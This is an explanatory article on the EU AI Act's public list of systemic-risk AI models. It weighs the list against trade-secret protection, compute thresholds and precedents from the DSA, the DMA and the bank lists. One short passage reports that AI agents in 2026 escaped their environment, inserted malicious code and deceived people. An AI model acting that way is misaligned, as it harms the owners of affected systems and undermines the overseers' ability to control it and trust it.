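# The EU's public list of systemic-risk AI models and the protection of trade secrets

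## What is the EU's public list of systemic-risk AI models?

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, classifies the most capable or most influential AI models as "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", or systemic-risk models for short. Article 52(6) requires the European Commission, the EU's executive body, to publish a list of these models and keep it up to date. The same sentence protects intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets. These two requirements are in tension because companies keep much about their systemic-risk models secret, and the legislators did not specify how far either requirement extends.

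The list belongs to the Act's chapter on general-purpose models. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a short overview of the law, the Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by level of risk. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, later added this chapter, which sorts models by their capabilities.

### General-purpose models

The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into many different products. The Parliament gives OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and the models of the French company Mistral as examples. A model needs at least something like a user interface to become an "AI system", such as a chatbot, and the Act has separate rules for AI systems.

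An AI model is a very large collection of numbers called weights. The developer starts with nearly random weights and runs training data, such as text, images, sound and computer code, through the model. The model might, for instance, predict the next word of a sentence. Software then compares the prediction with the real word and adjusts the weights to make the next prediction slightly better. After an enormous number of repetitions, the weights contain what the model has learned, and anyone who obtains them can run or copy the model.

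Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating point operations (FLOP). It is convenient for regulators because developers have to reserve computers in advance, so they can estimate the figure before training starts. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a working rule that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP (a one followed by 23 zeros) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. That amount of compute is typical for a model with one billion parameters (roughly, weights). A model above this threshold may still be too narrow to qualify, and one below it may be general enough. The Act presumes that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the first threshold.

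### Systemic risk

Article 3(65) sets three conditions for a systemic risk. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which excludes harms that weak models could also cause. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", from the developer to the companies that build on the model and then to their users.

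Loss of control is one example, and it stopped being hypothetical in 2026. An AI agent is a model with tools, such as a web browser, that carries out tasks on its own. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, pointed to agents that had escaped their environment, inserted malicious code and deceived people that summer. Such behaviour takes advanced capabilities, and an agent loose on other people's computers threatens public security. Because many companies may build their agents on one model, a bad tendency in that model can appear in all their products at once.

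"High-impact capabilities" are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, an early set of answers from the European Commission, accepts that the models in this category may change as the state of the art advances. The label does not mean that a provider has done anything wrong, and a provider generally cannot remove it by adding safeguards. The Commission's view, given in its answers to companies' questions, is that a well-guarded model still presents systemic risk, but at an acceptable level.

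### Who does what

A provider is a company or body, from any country, that develops a model or has one developed and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether for money or free of charge. The Commission alone supervises providers of general-purpose models. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, confirms its "exclusive competence" over these models. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that does this work, but under Article 3(47) the Act's references to the Office mean the Commission itself. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts assists the Commission, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The panel can send the Commission a "qualified alert" about a model, and the Commission can then designate that model as a systemic-risk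 model.

The status is expensive for a provider. Every provider of a general-purpose model has to write technical documentation (open-source developers can be exempt from this), adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page adds four duties for systemic-risk models:

- test the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
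- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

Providers can show they comply by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, or convince the Commission that another method is adequate. Open-source developers lose their exemption once their model is classified as posing systemic risk.

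These duties apply even if a model is missing from the list, because the list records a status that the model already has. For a model that crosses the compute threshold, the duties apply from that moment. For a designated model, they follow from the Commission's decision.

### Article 52(6), clause by clause

The provision is a single sentence, and the official text is on the European Commission's *Article 52* page. The Commission has a duty to publish the list because the provision uses the words "shall ensure", whereas two paragraphs earlier it "may" designate a model. "Ensure" is a little looser than "publish", so the Commission could presumably give the job to an agency or a contractor, but it would still be responsible for the result.

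The Commission must produce a "list of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The list covers the whole category, including both models the Commission designates by its own decision and models that qualify through their training compute. Its entries are models rather than companies or products, and the Commission treats all versions that one provider develops from the same large pre-training run (the first and most compute-intensive stage of training) as one model. A release with a new name may therefore legally be an old model, and the Commission concedes that it may take non-public technical details to tell. A list that followed this legal definition strictly could have one entry for several brand names.

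"Published" settles the audience. A file that only national authorities or business customers could open would not do.

The Commission must keep the list "up to date" indefinitely. This means removing models as well as adding them, since the Commission can accept a provider's argument that its model does not belong in the category, or reassess a designation. The category also follows the most advanced models of the day, so an accurate list could be out of date within months.

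The duty to publish the list is "without prejudice to" the need to protect intellectual property rights and "confidential business information or trade secrets" under EU and national law. This means the duty does not allow the Commission to reveal information that other laws protect. The phrase does not settle what should happen when publication and secrecy conflict, and it can be read in two ways. On one reading, the Commission lists every systemic-risk model but leaves out the sensitive details. On the other, it may also leave a model off the list altogether to protect secrets.

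The first reading seems better for any model that customers can buy or download, because its name is already public. The second has some merit for models whose names are not. Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold, which can happen before training ends and before the public knows the model exists. Such a model may not belong on the list yet, since the definition in Article 3 excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Internal use is a harder case, because the Commission counts a model as placed on the market if its provider uses it internally for something essential to a product or service for others in the EU. Such a model could qualify for the list even if its name has never been made public.

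### What the sentence leaves open

Article 52(6) does not specify what each entry must contain. A list of model names alone would arguably satisfy it. The Commission could choose to add the provider's name, the date of entry, the training compute and the reason for inclusion, subject to the secrecy clause. There is no deadline for the first edition and no interval for updates, whereas providers have two weeks to notify the Commission of a model. The format is also open, so a web page, a PDF or a searchable database would each count as publication. Nor does the provision specify who decides whether information is too secret to list. By default that has to be the Commission, because it has the duty to publish, though the EU's Court of Justice has the last word on what the Act means. Article 52(6) includes no procedure for providers to object before an entry appears or for outsiders to challenge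 an omission.

The legislators did not fill these gaps when they amended the Act in 2026. Regulation 2026/1744, known as the AI Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and left Article 52 unchanged. Its amendments, which follow the Act's numerical order, skip from Article 50 to Article 56, and the Commission's online text, which labels the passages that the Omnibus added or amended, has no such label in Article 52. The closest relevant change is a reworded Article 97, on the Commission's powers to adopt delegated acts (binding secondary rules). Those powers cover the compute threshold and the criteria for designation but not the list, so the Commission cannot use a delegated act to specify what an entry must contain.

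Other parts of the same regulation are drafted much more exactly. A new Article 75d covers the AI Office's decisions against companies whose AI systems, as distinct from models, it supervises. It requires the Office to publish the parties' names, the main content of the decision and any penalties, with regard for confidential information. If a company under investigation wants to see the file and the parties disagree about business secrets, the Office can set the terms of disclosure. The public database of high-risk AI systems has its own annex listing what companies must enter, and the Omnibus deleted two of the items for one group of systems. Legislators evidently knew how to specify a public record. The wording alone doesn't show whether they left the list of systemic-risk models vague on purpose, to give the Commission room, or simply gave it little thought.

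### The timetable

The chapter on general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* page. From that day, providers had to meet their duties for new models, and Article 52(6) bound the Commission. One could argue that the list was due at once, or that it falls due only when the Commission has a first confirmed model to put on it. The second reading is generous to the Commission, but it is hard to rule out because the text sets no deadline.

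The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties. Since then it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Many early reports said that the investigative powers started together with the duties, but the law firm Simmons & Simmons pointed out in *Enforcement of the EU AI Act* that they should not apply in full so soon. On 11 September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier said that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. The Commission would not say which model versions are available in the EU, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* ("EU threatens AI providers with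 model recall"). A reasonably detailed public list would provide much of that information.

The last date is 2 August 2027, the deadline for providers of models that were already on the market before 2 August 2025. The Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change this date or the two before it. Because later versions from the same pre-training run count as the same model, a release with a 2026 name can still fall under the 2027 deadline. The extra time applies only to providers and does not suspend the Commission's duty to publish. However, a provider may argue that it need not notify an older model before 2027, and the Commission then has to find out about the model on its own. Article 52(1) allows it to designate a systemic-risk model that it becomes aware of without a notification.

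## Why do regulators publish lists like this, and what have such lists achieved?

Article 52(6) gives no reason for publishing the list. The most practical reason is legal certainty for companies that build on someone else's model, because their duties can depend on whether it is a systemic-risk model. A public list also shows researchers and complainants which providers have the heavier duties, and lets outsiders check whether the Commission applies the category consistently. Regulators already publish similar lists of online platforms, banks and AI services, and some have existed long enough to check whether publication brings these benefits in practice.

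### Companies that build on a model

A downstream modifier is a company that further trains or alters another provider's model. Suppose a software company in Lyon downloads a model whose weights are public and trains it further on a huge collection of legal documents. If the result differs enough from the original, the Lyon company should count as the provider of a new model, with a provider's duties, but the AI Act does not specify how much difference is enough. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set the threshold at a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, a modification meets that threshold if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The limit is relative because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute.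 The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The Lyon company may be unable to apply this rule. Training compute is typically proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data. The company can count the parameters in the weights it downloaded, but it may not know how much data the provider used. If a modifier does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed limit. This limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original is a systemic-risk model, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) otherwise. Because the first limit is a hundred times the second, the company needs to know the original's status before it can work out its own.

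The table shows the results for a modifier that must use the fixed limits. It excludes modifications so large that the new model would exceed 10^25 FLOP on its own.

| Compute used for the modification | Original is a systemic-risk model | Original is not |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Modifier is not a provider | Modifier is not a provider |
| From 3.3 × 10^22 to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | Modifier is not a provider | Provider of a general-purpose model |
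| Above 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | Provider of a systemic-risk model | Provider of a general-purpose model |

Suppose the Lyon company used 10^24 FLOP, which puts it in the middle row. If the original is a systemic-risk model, the company is well under its limit and has no duties as a provider. If the original is not a systemic-risk model, the company used thirty times the limit and has a provider's basic duties, but only for the modification and the data it added. For a rough cost estimate, suppose a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour. Computing would then cost about $46,000 at the lower limit, $4.6 million at the upper limit, and $1.4 million for the company's own training run.

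A modifier has more room when the original model is riskier, because the fixed limit stands in for a third of a much larger number. A modifier that crosses this higher limit has to notify the Commission and take on all the duties for systemic-risk models, since the Commission presumes that the modified model has high-impact capabilities too.

The Commission wrote in July 2025 that few modifications might meet its criterion so far and that the rule was mainly forward-looking. That is easy to believe when the threshold is a third of a frontier model's compute, but harder to believe for the lower fixed limit, because many companies can afford the $46,000 needed to reach it.

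If the list omits a systemic-risk model, the Lyon company applies the lower limit and, with its 10^24 FLOP, takes on duties it doesn't have. If the list still includes a model that the Commission has removed from the category, the company applies a limit a hundred times too high and may break the rules without knowing it. For modifiers like this one, it is therefore at least as important that the Commission delists models promptly as that it adds new ones promptly.

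The reason a model is listed can also matter. If a designated model took only 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, a third of that is 10^24. But a modifier that cannot find out the figure gets a limit of 3.3 × 10^24, more than the entire original training run. If the list showed whether each model qualified by compute or by designation, modifiers would at least know that the fixed limit may exceed a third of a designated model's training compute.

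An official list gives everyone the same answer about whether a model is classified as posing systemic risk. A large customer with a contract can ask the provider, but a modifier who downloads the weights from a public website has no contract, and the provider may be disputing the model's status with the Commission at the time.

Downstream companies in China use a public register in much this way. Under the country's 2023 rules, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must pass a security assessment and file the service with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, has published the filed services since April 2024 and adds new ones in batches. It counted 302 at the end of 2024. The first edition gave the model's name, the company, its province and the filing date. A company that builds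 an app on a filed model can generally use a lighter local registration and must show its users which filed model the app relies on, so it has a direct reason to look the model up.

Companies must file before they can offer the service in China, so an entry on the Chinese register is close to a permit, while an entry on the EU's list gives no permission. The Chinese case is decent evidence that businesses can use a register with only a few plain fields, but poor evidence on whether publication changes how companies behave, because any such effect is hard to separate from the effect of the permit.

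### Scrutiny of providers and of the regulator

With a public list, outsiders can see which providers have the extra duties for systemic-risk models, which they need to know before they can ask whether a provider is meeting them. Article 89 of the AI Act gives downstream providers the right to lodge complaints about a model's provider. Without a list, a company that complains about missing safety tests might first have to show that the model is in the category, using technical details that only the provider holds.

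The Commission relies heavily on what providers tell it. In November 2026, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain sent EU leaders an open letter (summarised in Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They argue that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify claims about compute use and test results. The letter is about verification by the authorities, not about the list, but a list would give outside experts an easy way to help. A researcher who estimates that a model took far more than 10^25 FLOP to train could see that it is missing and ask why.

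The closest precedent is the list under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. Services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU fall under its strictest rules once the Commission designates them as "very large online platforms" or "very large online search engines". Article 33(6), reproduced in the compliance firm Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires the Commission to have a list of these services published in the EU's official gazette and to keep it up to date.

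The Official Journal of the European Union's *Very large online platforms and very large online search engines* (2024) lists 22 services and has only four fields: the service, its type, the date of the decision and the date of publication. The Commission designated the first group on 25 April 2023, but the Journal did not publish them until 14 July, 80 days later. The February 2024 edition still lists "Twitter", which its owner had renamed X the previous summer.

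The European Commission also maintains a far more useful web page on the same services. On 6 November 2026 it covered 28 designated services and one formerly designated service. Each entry gives the provider, the service and its type, the number of users, the responsible national authority and a dated history of enforcement, mostly with links to the documents. AliExpress's entry, for example, runs from its designation in April 2023 through several requests for information to a fine of €550 million in July 2026. An earlier version of the page is dated 24 July 2026. The Commission issued new preliminary findings against TikTok on both dates, which suggests that officials update the page in response to events rather than at fixed intervals.

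Article 33(6) does not require this level of detail, but the Commission evidently decided that a fuller record was worth having. It could do the same under Article 52(6), subject to the secrecy clause. The user numbers show one way to handle an awkward figure. Most of them come from the companies, with a note that the Commission may disagree with their methods. The entries for Pornhub and Booking.com give only "above 45" million, which shows that each service meets the threshold without disclosing its exact number.

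The web page is weaker as a check on the Commission. It marks the decisions for nine designations as "not yet available", including those for Pornhub and XVideos, which the Commission designated in December 2023, nearly three years before the November update. Because the public cannot read the Commission's full reasoning in these cases, it is hard to judge whether similar services got similar treatment.

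The list under the Digital Markets Act (DMA) does better on this point. The DMA is a competition law for "gatekeepers", large digital companies that other businesses depend on to reach customers. Article 4, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 2 (Art. 3 - 4)*, requires the European Commission to look for new gatekeepers at least once a year and to publish and update its list "on an on-going basis". In May 2026 the Commission's *Gatekeepers Portal* showed seven companies with 23 services between them. Besides the names, the main field is a case number for each service, which lets a reader find the case documents.

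*The rhyme and reason of gatekeeper designation under the Digital Markets Act* analyses the first 34 designation decisions and the criteria that companies can use to contest their status. It also covers decisions in which the Commission declined to designate a service, which are especially useful for understanding where a category ends. This analysis could not have been done from a list of names alone. The equivalent for the AI list would be published reasons for accepting a provider's argument that its model does not belong in the category. Those reasons are more likely than a name to contain trade secrets.

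No one has measured the benefits of being named under the DSA or the DMA separately from the effects of being regulated. Agence Europe's *Commission identifies massive risks on online platforms* describes a report that found the largest platforms' measures against risks effective, but the platforms took those measures because the DSA obliges them to. *The Impact of the EU's Digital Markets Act* (Verlooy, Meier and colleagues, 2025) studied how investors reacted to the DMA as a whole. It found that the market responded well to the announcements, but the optimism faded once gatekeepers began to implement the rules. The Commission concluded in its own review that the DMA is "fit for purpose". The American think tank AEI disputes this in *The EU's marking of its own Digital Markets Act homework found wanting*, but that dispute also concerns the DMA's rules and has little to do with its list.

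### Are the names already known?

A sceptic could say that the AI list would waste officials' time, since only a handful of companies can afford to train models of this size and everybody knows who they are. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) named Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Mistral before the rules applied. On this view, companies would carry on as before once the Commission published the list.

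That is fair for the most famous models. But The Star's sentence covers systemic-risk models and ordinary foundation models together, so a reader can't tell which of the five companies has a model in the stricter category. It also names companies, while the duties attach to particular models. The Lyon company has to know about the model it downloaded, and it doesn't help that the developer is well known.

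The platform list, too, is least useful for obvious entries such as Google Search, which everyone already knew was large. ChatGPT was a harder case, because the DSA predates it and lawyers could argue about whether a chatbot is a search engine. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) recall in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that they explored ways to designate it three years earlier. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT's search function, which had 159.1 million monthly users in the EU. The designation requires risk assessments, independent audits and access to data for researchers.

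The companies had supplied the user numbers themselves, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). Reddit and Roblox joined the list on the same day as ChatGPT, and all three services have until the end of December to comply. Anyone following their published figures could have predicted the designations, but not the date from which the stricter rules would apply.

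It is even harder to guess when a service has left the list. The DSA requires the Commission to end a designation once a service has stayed below the threshold for an uninterrupted year. The Commission ended the designation of Stripchat, a pornography site, on 27 May 2025, and the site's extra duties lapsed four months later. The web page still shows the entry, with a note on what happened. This is better than deleting the entry, because someone looking into Stripchat's conduct in 2024 needs to know which rules applied then.

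The AI category has more of these borderline cases than the platform category. They include models the Commission designates even though they are below the compute threshold, models a downstream company has heavily modified, and models whose provider has persuaded the Commission that they pose no systemic risk. Outsiders cannot reliably identify any of these from public information. The sceptic would have a point if the list contained only the dozen best-known models.

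### Stigma and prestige

Another objection is that an official label can mislead buyers. A hospital choosing between two models might read "systemic risk" as "dangerous" and pick the unlisted one. That could be the worse choice, since the AI Act requires extra safety testing only for systemic-risk models. A start-up might also mislead buyers by advertising its entry as official proof that it had reached the frontier, which the Commission never meant the list to certify.

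The best evidence comes from banking. Every November, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, publishes a list of "global systemically important banks", whose failure could damage the whole financial system. The *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025) dates the practice to 2011.

The 2026 list, published on 25 November, has the same 29 banks as the year before, according to 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026) ("2026 list of global systemically important banks published"). It sorts them into five buckets, and banks in higher buckets must hold more capital. The extra requirement is 1% in the first bucket, 1.5% in the second and 2% in the third. BNP Paribas moved up from the second bucket to the third this year, and the Japanese bank MUFG moved down from the second to the first. JPMorgan Chase is alone in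 the fourth bucket, and the fifth is empty.

The public can see more than the banks' names and buckets. The score behind each bank's position is based on thirteen indicators of its size, its links with other institutions, how easily others could replace it, its complexity and its cross-border business. The FSB's page links to the banks' own disclosures. The Basel Committee (2025), which sets international standards for banking supervision, publishes the individual banks' indicators and the global totals needed for the calculation, so an analyst can check much of a bank's score. No list of platforms or AI services gives outsiders as much information.

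Economists have used event studies, which compare a price around an announcement with the price expected without it, to look for stigma in market prices. Andries, Nistor and Sprincean studied the European Banking Authority's list of "other systemically important institutions", which are banks that matter more to one country's economy than to the world's. Share prices fell at first, which they call a stigma effect, but investors then changed their view in the days around the publication.

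The market for credit default swaps shows a similar pattern. A credit default swap is a kind of insurance against a borrower's default, and its price, or spread, rises when investors think default is more likely. *The Market Impact of Systemic Risk Capital Surcharges* (2020) reports that spreads rose after the announcement of a higher capital requirement and fell after that of a lower one. This is a little surprising, since more capital should make a bank safer. Investors may at first have taken the higher requirement as bad news about the bank. Spreads later returned to their earlier level.

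*Do CDS markets care about the G-SIB status?* uses the prices of European banks' shares and credit default swaps to examine whether being on the FSB's list is good or bad news for a bank's shareholders and lenders. The results are more mixed for recent lists than for the early ones, possibly because the later lists contained less news. That would make sense, since the list hardly changes and the 2026 edition contained no new banks.

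These findings make lasting stigma among investors look unlikely, but they don't fully apply to AI. A bank that joins the list also has to raise its capital, so the studies cannot separate the effect of being listed from the cost of the rules. A listed bank may also benefit because lenders expect the government to rescue it, and nobody expects a government to rescue an AI model. Share prices would also be a poor measure of stigma for AI, since a single model is a small part of Alphabet's or Meta's business. Hospitals and ministries may also react differently from traders, who follow these matters professionally.

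The Commission could address much of the problem by stating, in two sentences at the top of the list, that an entry reflects a model's capabilities or impact and is neither a finding of fault nor a mark of quality.

### Changing behaviour to stay off a list

Companies may change their behavior to avoid a listing or get a milder one, as banks have done with the FSB's list. Regulators scored banks on year-end figures, so a bank could shrink some of its positions in December and expand them again in January. FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank ‘window dressing’* reports that the Committee found sizeable adjustments around that date, particularly in derivatives, and attributed about half of the year-end contractions it observed to this practice.

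The Basel Committee proposed scoring banks on their averages over the whole year, according to Finadium's *Basel Committee consults on G-SIB window dressing*. Retail Banker International's *Big banks called out for window dressing their balance sheets* explains that the Committee preferred daily averages. A bank would then have to stay smaller all year to benefit.

Meta made a more substantial change to get Facebook Marketplace off the gatekeeper list. According to a European Commission (2026) report on the DMA, Meta removed business users from Marketplace and asked for its release from the list in March 2024. The Commission agreed in April 2025, after finding that the service had fewer than 10,000 active business users in 2024. The law allows for this, but it is less clear whether the change helped anyone, because the DMA exists partly to protect business users and here they lost access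 to the service.

A provider of an AI model has fewer options. Training compute is cumulative, so a provider cannot lower it temporarily at year-end, and a model that has crossed 10^25 FLOP stays above that threshold. A provider can, however, plan a training run that ends just short of the threshold. It can also lean towards a low estimate, since the Commission's guidelines let providers approximate where precise information is missing, as long as they describe their method. The Commission can designate models below the threshold, which limits what a provider could gain from either approach.

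In all these cases the companies were mainly trying to avoid the rules that come with the status. The banks wanted to hold less capital, and platforms object to the costs of supervision. Kroet (2025), in *EU Commission gathered €58m in fees for supervising digital platforms*, reports that the Commission charged the largest platforms €58.2 million for supervising them and that several went to court over the fees. An unpublished list would have left nearly all of these incentives in place. The risk of gaming is a good reason to choose the criteria carefully and to let outsiders see the numbers where the law allows, but a weak reason for keeping the list secret.

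### Attackers, and a register with a closed section

The weights of a very capable model are worth stealing, and an official list would help thieves identify the most valuable ones. If the entries also included a model's training compute, or the Commission's reason for designating it, such as unusual autonomy, attackers could rank the targets. The list would therefore publicize information that companies following good security practice try not to advertise.

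The danger that the list would help attackers choose targets seems small for models on sale. Their providers publish benchmark results, so an attacker already has a better ranking than the Commission could supply. The objection also conflicts with the complaint that everyone already knows the names, since both can hardly be true of the same model. The objection is much stronger for a model that its provider uses only internally, because a foreign intelligence service may not know the model's name or even that it exists.

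The AI Act handles sensitive entries differently in its database of high-risk AI systems. These include systems used for hiring, exam marking or policing, and the European Commission says in its answers to companies that providers will have to register them. Each public entry must include the provider's contact details, the system's trade name and purpose, a short description of its inputs and operating logic, its market status and the countries where it is available. Providers enter these details themselves and must keep them up to date.

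Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see, and their entries contain fewer details. Legislators decided in advance which kinds of system are sensitive, so officials do not have to weigh each entry. This approach is simple and predictable, but it means that the public learns least about the systems used by police and border guards, which people arguably have the most reason to examine.

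There is no evidence yet on how well this works, because the Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules. Article 52(6) does not provide for a closed section, but the Commission presumably needs an internal record of the models that providers report to it. It could keep unreleased models there and move them to the public list on the day they reach the market. That would address most of the concern about attackers without making the public list less useful to a company like the one in Lyon, which can only build on models it can get.

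### How the wording compares

The DSA's Article 33(6) and the AI Act's Article 52(6) share the phrases "shall ensure" and "shall keep that list up to date", so the AI Act's drafters probably borrowed the sentence from the DSA. They left out the requirement to publish in the official gazette and added the secrecy clause.

None of the other lists has a clause on trade secrets in the provision that creates it. The DSA and the DMA do not mention trade secrets in their sentences on the list, but both protect business secrets in other articles, and companies have gone to court over what the Commission may publish. The FSB's list has no statute behind it because the FSB cannot make law. The database of high-risk systems relies on its closed section, and China's rules place a duty of secrecy on the officials who assess a service.

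The most likely reason for the difference is that the other lists contain little that companies keep secret. The DSA already makes platforms publish their user numbers, and large banks have to disclose the indicators behind their scores, but the AI Act does not require providers to publish their training compute. A list that only named models already on sale would hardly need a secrecy clause, so the clause is some evidence that legislators expected more detailed entries, or entries for models the public does not yet know about. The evidence is weak, because drafters of EU laws add such clauses very freely.

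## How does an AI model qualify for the list, and how can it come off?

A model enters the systemic-risk category if it has high-impact capabilities, which the AI Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 FLOP. It also enters the category if the Commission designates it after concluding that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a model with high-impact capabilities.

Compute is only a stand-in for capabilities. *Article 51* makes capabilities the legal condition and says they are to be evaluated using "appropriate technical tools and methodologies". *Recital 111* in the Act's preamble, as published by the European Commission, describes compute as "one of the relevant approximations" and the threshold as an initial one.

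This leaves a gap for efficient models. Suppose a company in Tallinn trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and it matches the best models on the market. Its capabilities make it a systemic-risk model under Article 51, and Article 52(1) ties the duty to notify to that same condition. But under the European Commission's guidelines, a company needs to notify only when its model meets a requirement that triggers the presumption. In July 2025 the only such requirements were the compute threshold and the separate limit for downstream modifiers. The company could reasonably conclude that it need not notify anyone, and the Commission would probably have to designate the model to settle the matter.

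### Estimating training compute

The usual estimate for a language model is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) explains the factor of 6. Running one token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, and working backwards to calculate how each weight should change takes about four more.

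Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the threshold. The formula leaves out some of the extra computation that long texts require, but this hardly matters here. Erben and colleagues compare the result with a detailed calculation, which gives 4.06 × 10^25, and the two differ by about 6%.

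Providers can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the training time, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed the chips achieved in practice. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of about 10^15 operations per second. Assuming they ran at 40% of their peak (the usual range is 20% to 60%), the run passed 10^25 FLOP after about 18 days and took about 68 days in total.

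For "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, N in the formula should include only the active parameters. A model with a trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active, trained on 20 trillion tokens would have a training compute of about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold. An outsider who knew the total number of parameters but not the active number would get 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, twenty times too much.

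The Act counts cumulative compute, so a provider has to include more than the compute used in the main training run. The European Commission's general rule is to include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a provider generates 100 training examples with another model and keeps the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 is included, unless the examples are publicly accessible. Compute used for safety tests and failed experiments is not included.

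The compute used to train a larger "parent" model also doesn't count toward the threshold when a smaller model learns to imitate it, a technique called distillation. A company could therefore distil a frontier model into a small one that stays below the threshold and keeps much of the parent's ability. The Commission can still designate the small model, but it would not notice the model from the compute figure alone.

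If a provider merges the weights of ten models that each took 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the guidelines appear to require adding up the training compute of all ten. The total, 2 × 10^25 FLOP, is over the threshold. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the largest component, which would put the merged model well under the threshold. They concede that providers might exploit this rule by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones, though they had seen no sign of this.

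Providers may use any method that they believe is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. Near the threshold, a provider could in good faith estimate 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that actually took 1.2 × 10^25, and so never notify the Commission.

### Notifying the Commission

A provider's two weeks to notify the European Commission can start before the model is trained. The Commission expects providers to estimate the total training compute before the main training run begins. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the two weeks start then. If it is below, the provider has to keep monitoring its compute use for as long as it develops the model, because later training could take the total over the threshold.

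According to *Recital 112* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), early notice is especially useful for open-source models because protective measures are harder to put in place after a model is released.

Erben and colleagues favour having a company report its compute estimate when it commits its computing resources, usually in the last few weeks before training. Three to twelve months before training, a typical company is still planning its infrastructure, so any estimate is very uncertain. After training, the figure is exact, but the money is spent and the model exists. The researchers also suggest follow-up reports after training and again when the model is final. Article 52 requires neither follow-up, so the Commission has to get later information through the provider's other duties or by requesting it.

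A notification must include the information needed to show that the model meets the requirement. For the compute threshold, the guidelines ask in particular for two things:

- the estimated compute in FLOP, to two significant figures (for Llama 3.1 405B, this would be 3.8 × 10^25);
- a description of how the provider estimated it, including any approximations.

With a 30% margin, 3.8 × 10^25 could mean any value from about 2.7 × 10^25 to 4.9 × 10^25, so the two significant figures suggest more precision than the number has.

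Erben and colleagues would have asked for much more, including the number and type of chips, the length of the training run, the expected utilisation and the basic architecture. They also wanted every provider to report both a hardware estimate and a parameter estimate so officials could compare them. The Commission lets providers choose one method. This makes notification less work and keeps more technical detail inside the company, but it gives officials less to check the figure against.

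### Contesting the classification

Under Article 52(2), a provider whose model is above the threshold can still argue that it does not belong in the category, by submitting "sufficiently substantiated arguments" with its notification that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. The provider bears the burden of proof. If it disputes that the model has the high-impact capabilities presumed above the threshold, the European Commission considers whether its arguments "manifestly" call that presumption into question, so a merely plausible case will probably fail.

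Disputing the model's capabilities is probably still the best approach. They are judged against the most advanced models at the time of notification, so the standard rises as those models improve. Erben and colleagues report that the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. If that pace has continued, leading models now take six to eight times as much compute as they did when the rules began to apply in August 2025. The Commission also considers how far a model exceeds the threshold. A provider with a new model at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP therefore has a much better case in late 2026 than it would have had in August 2025.

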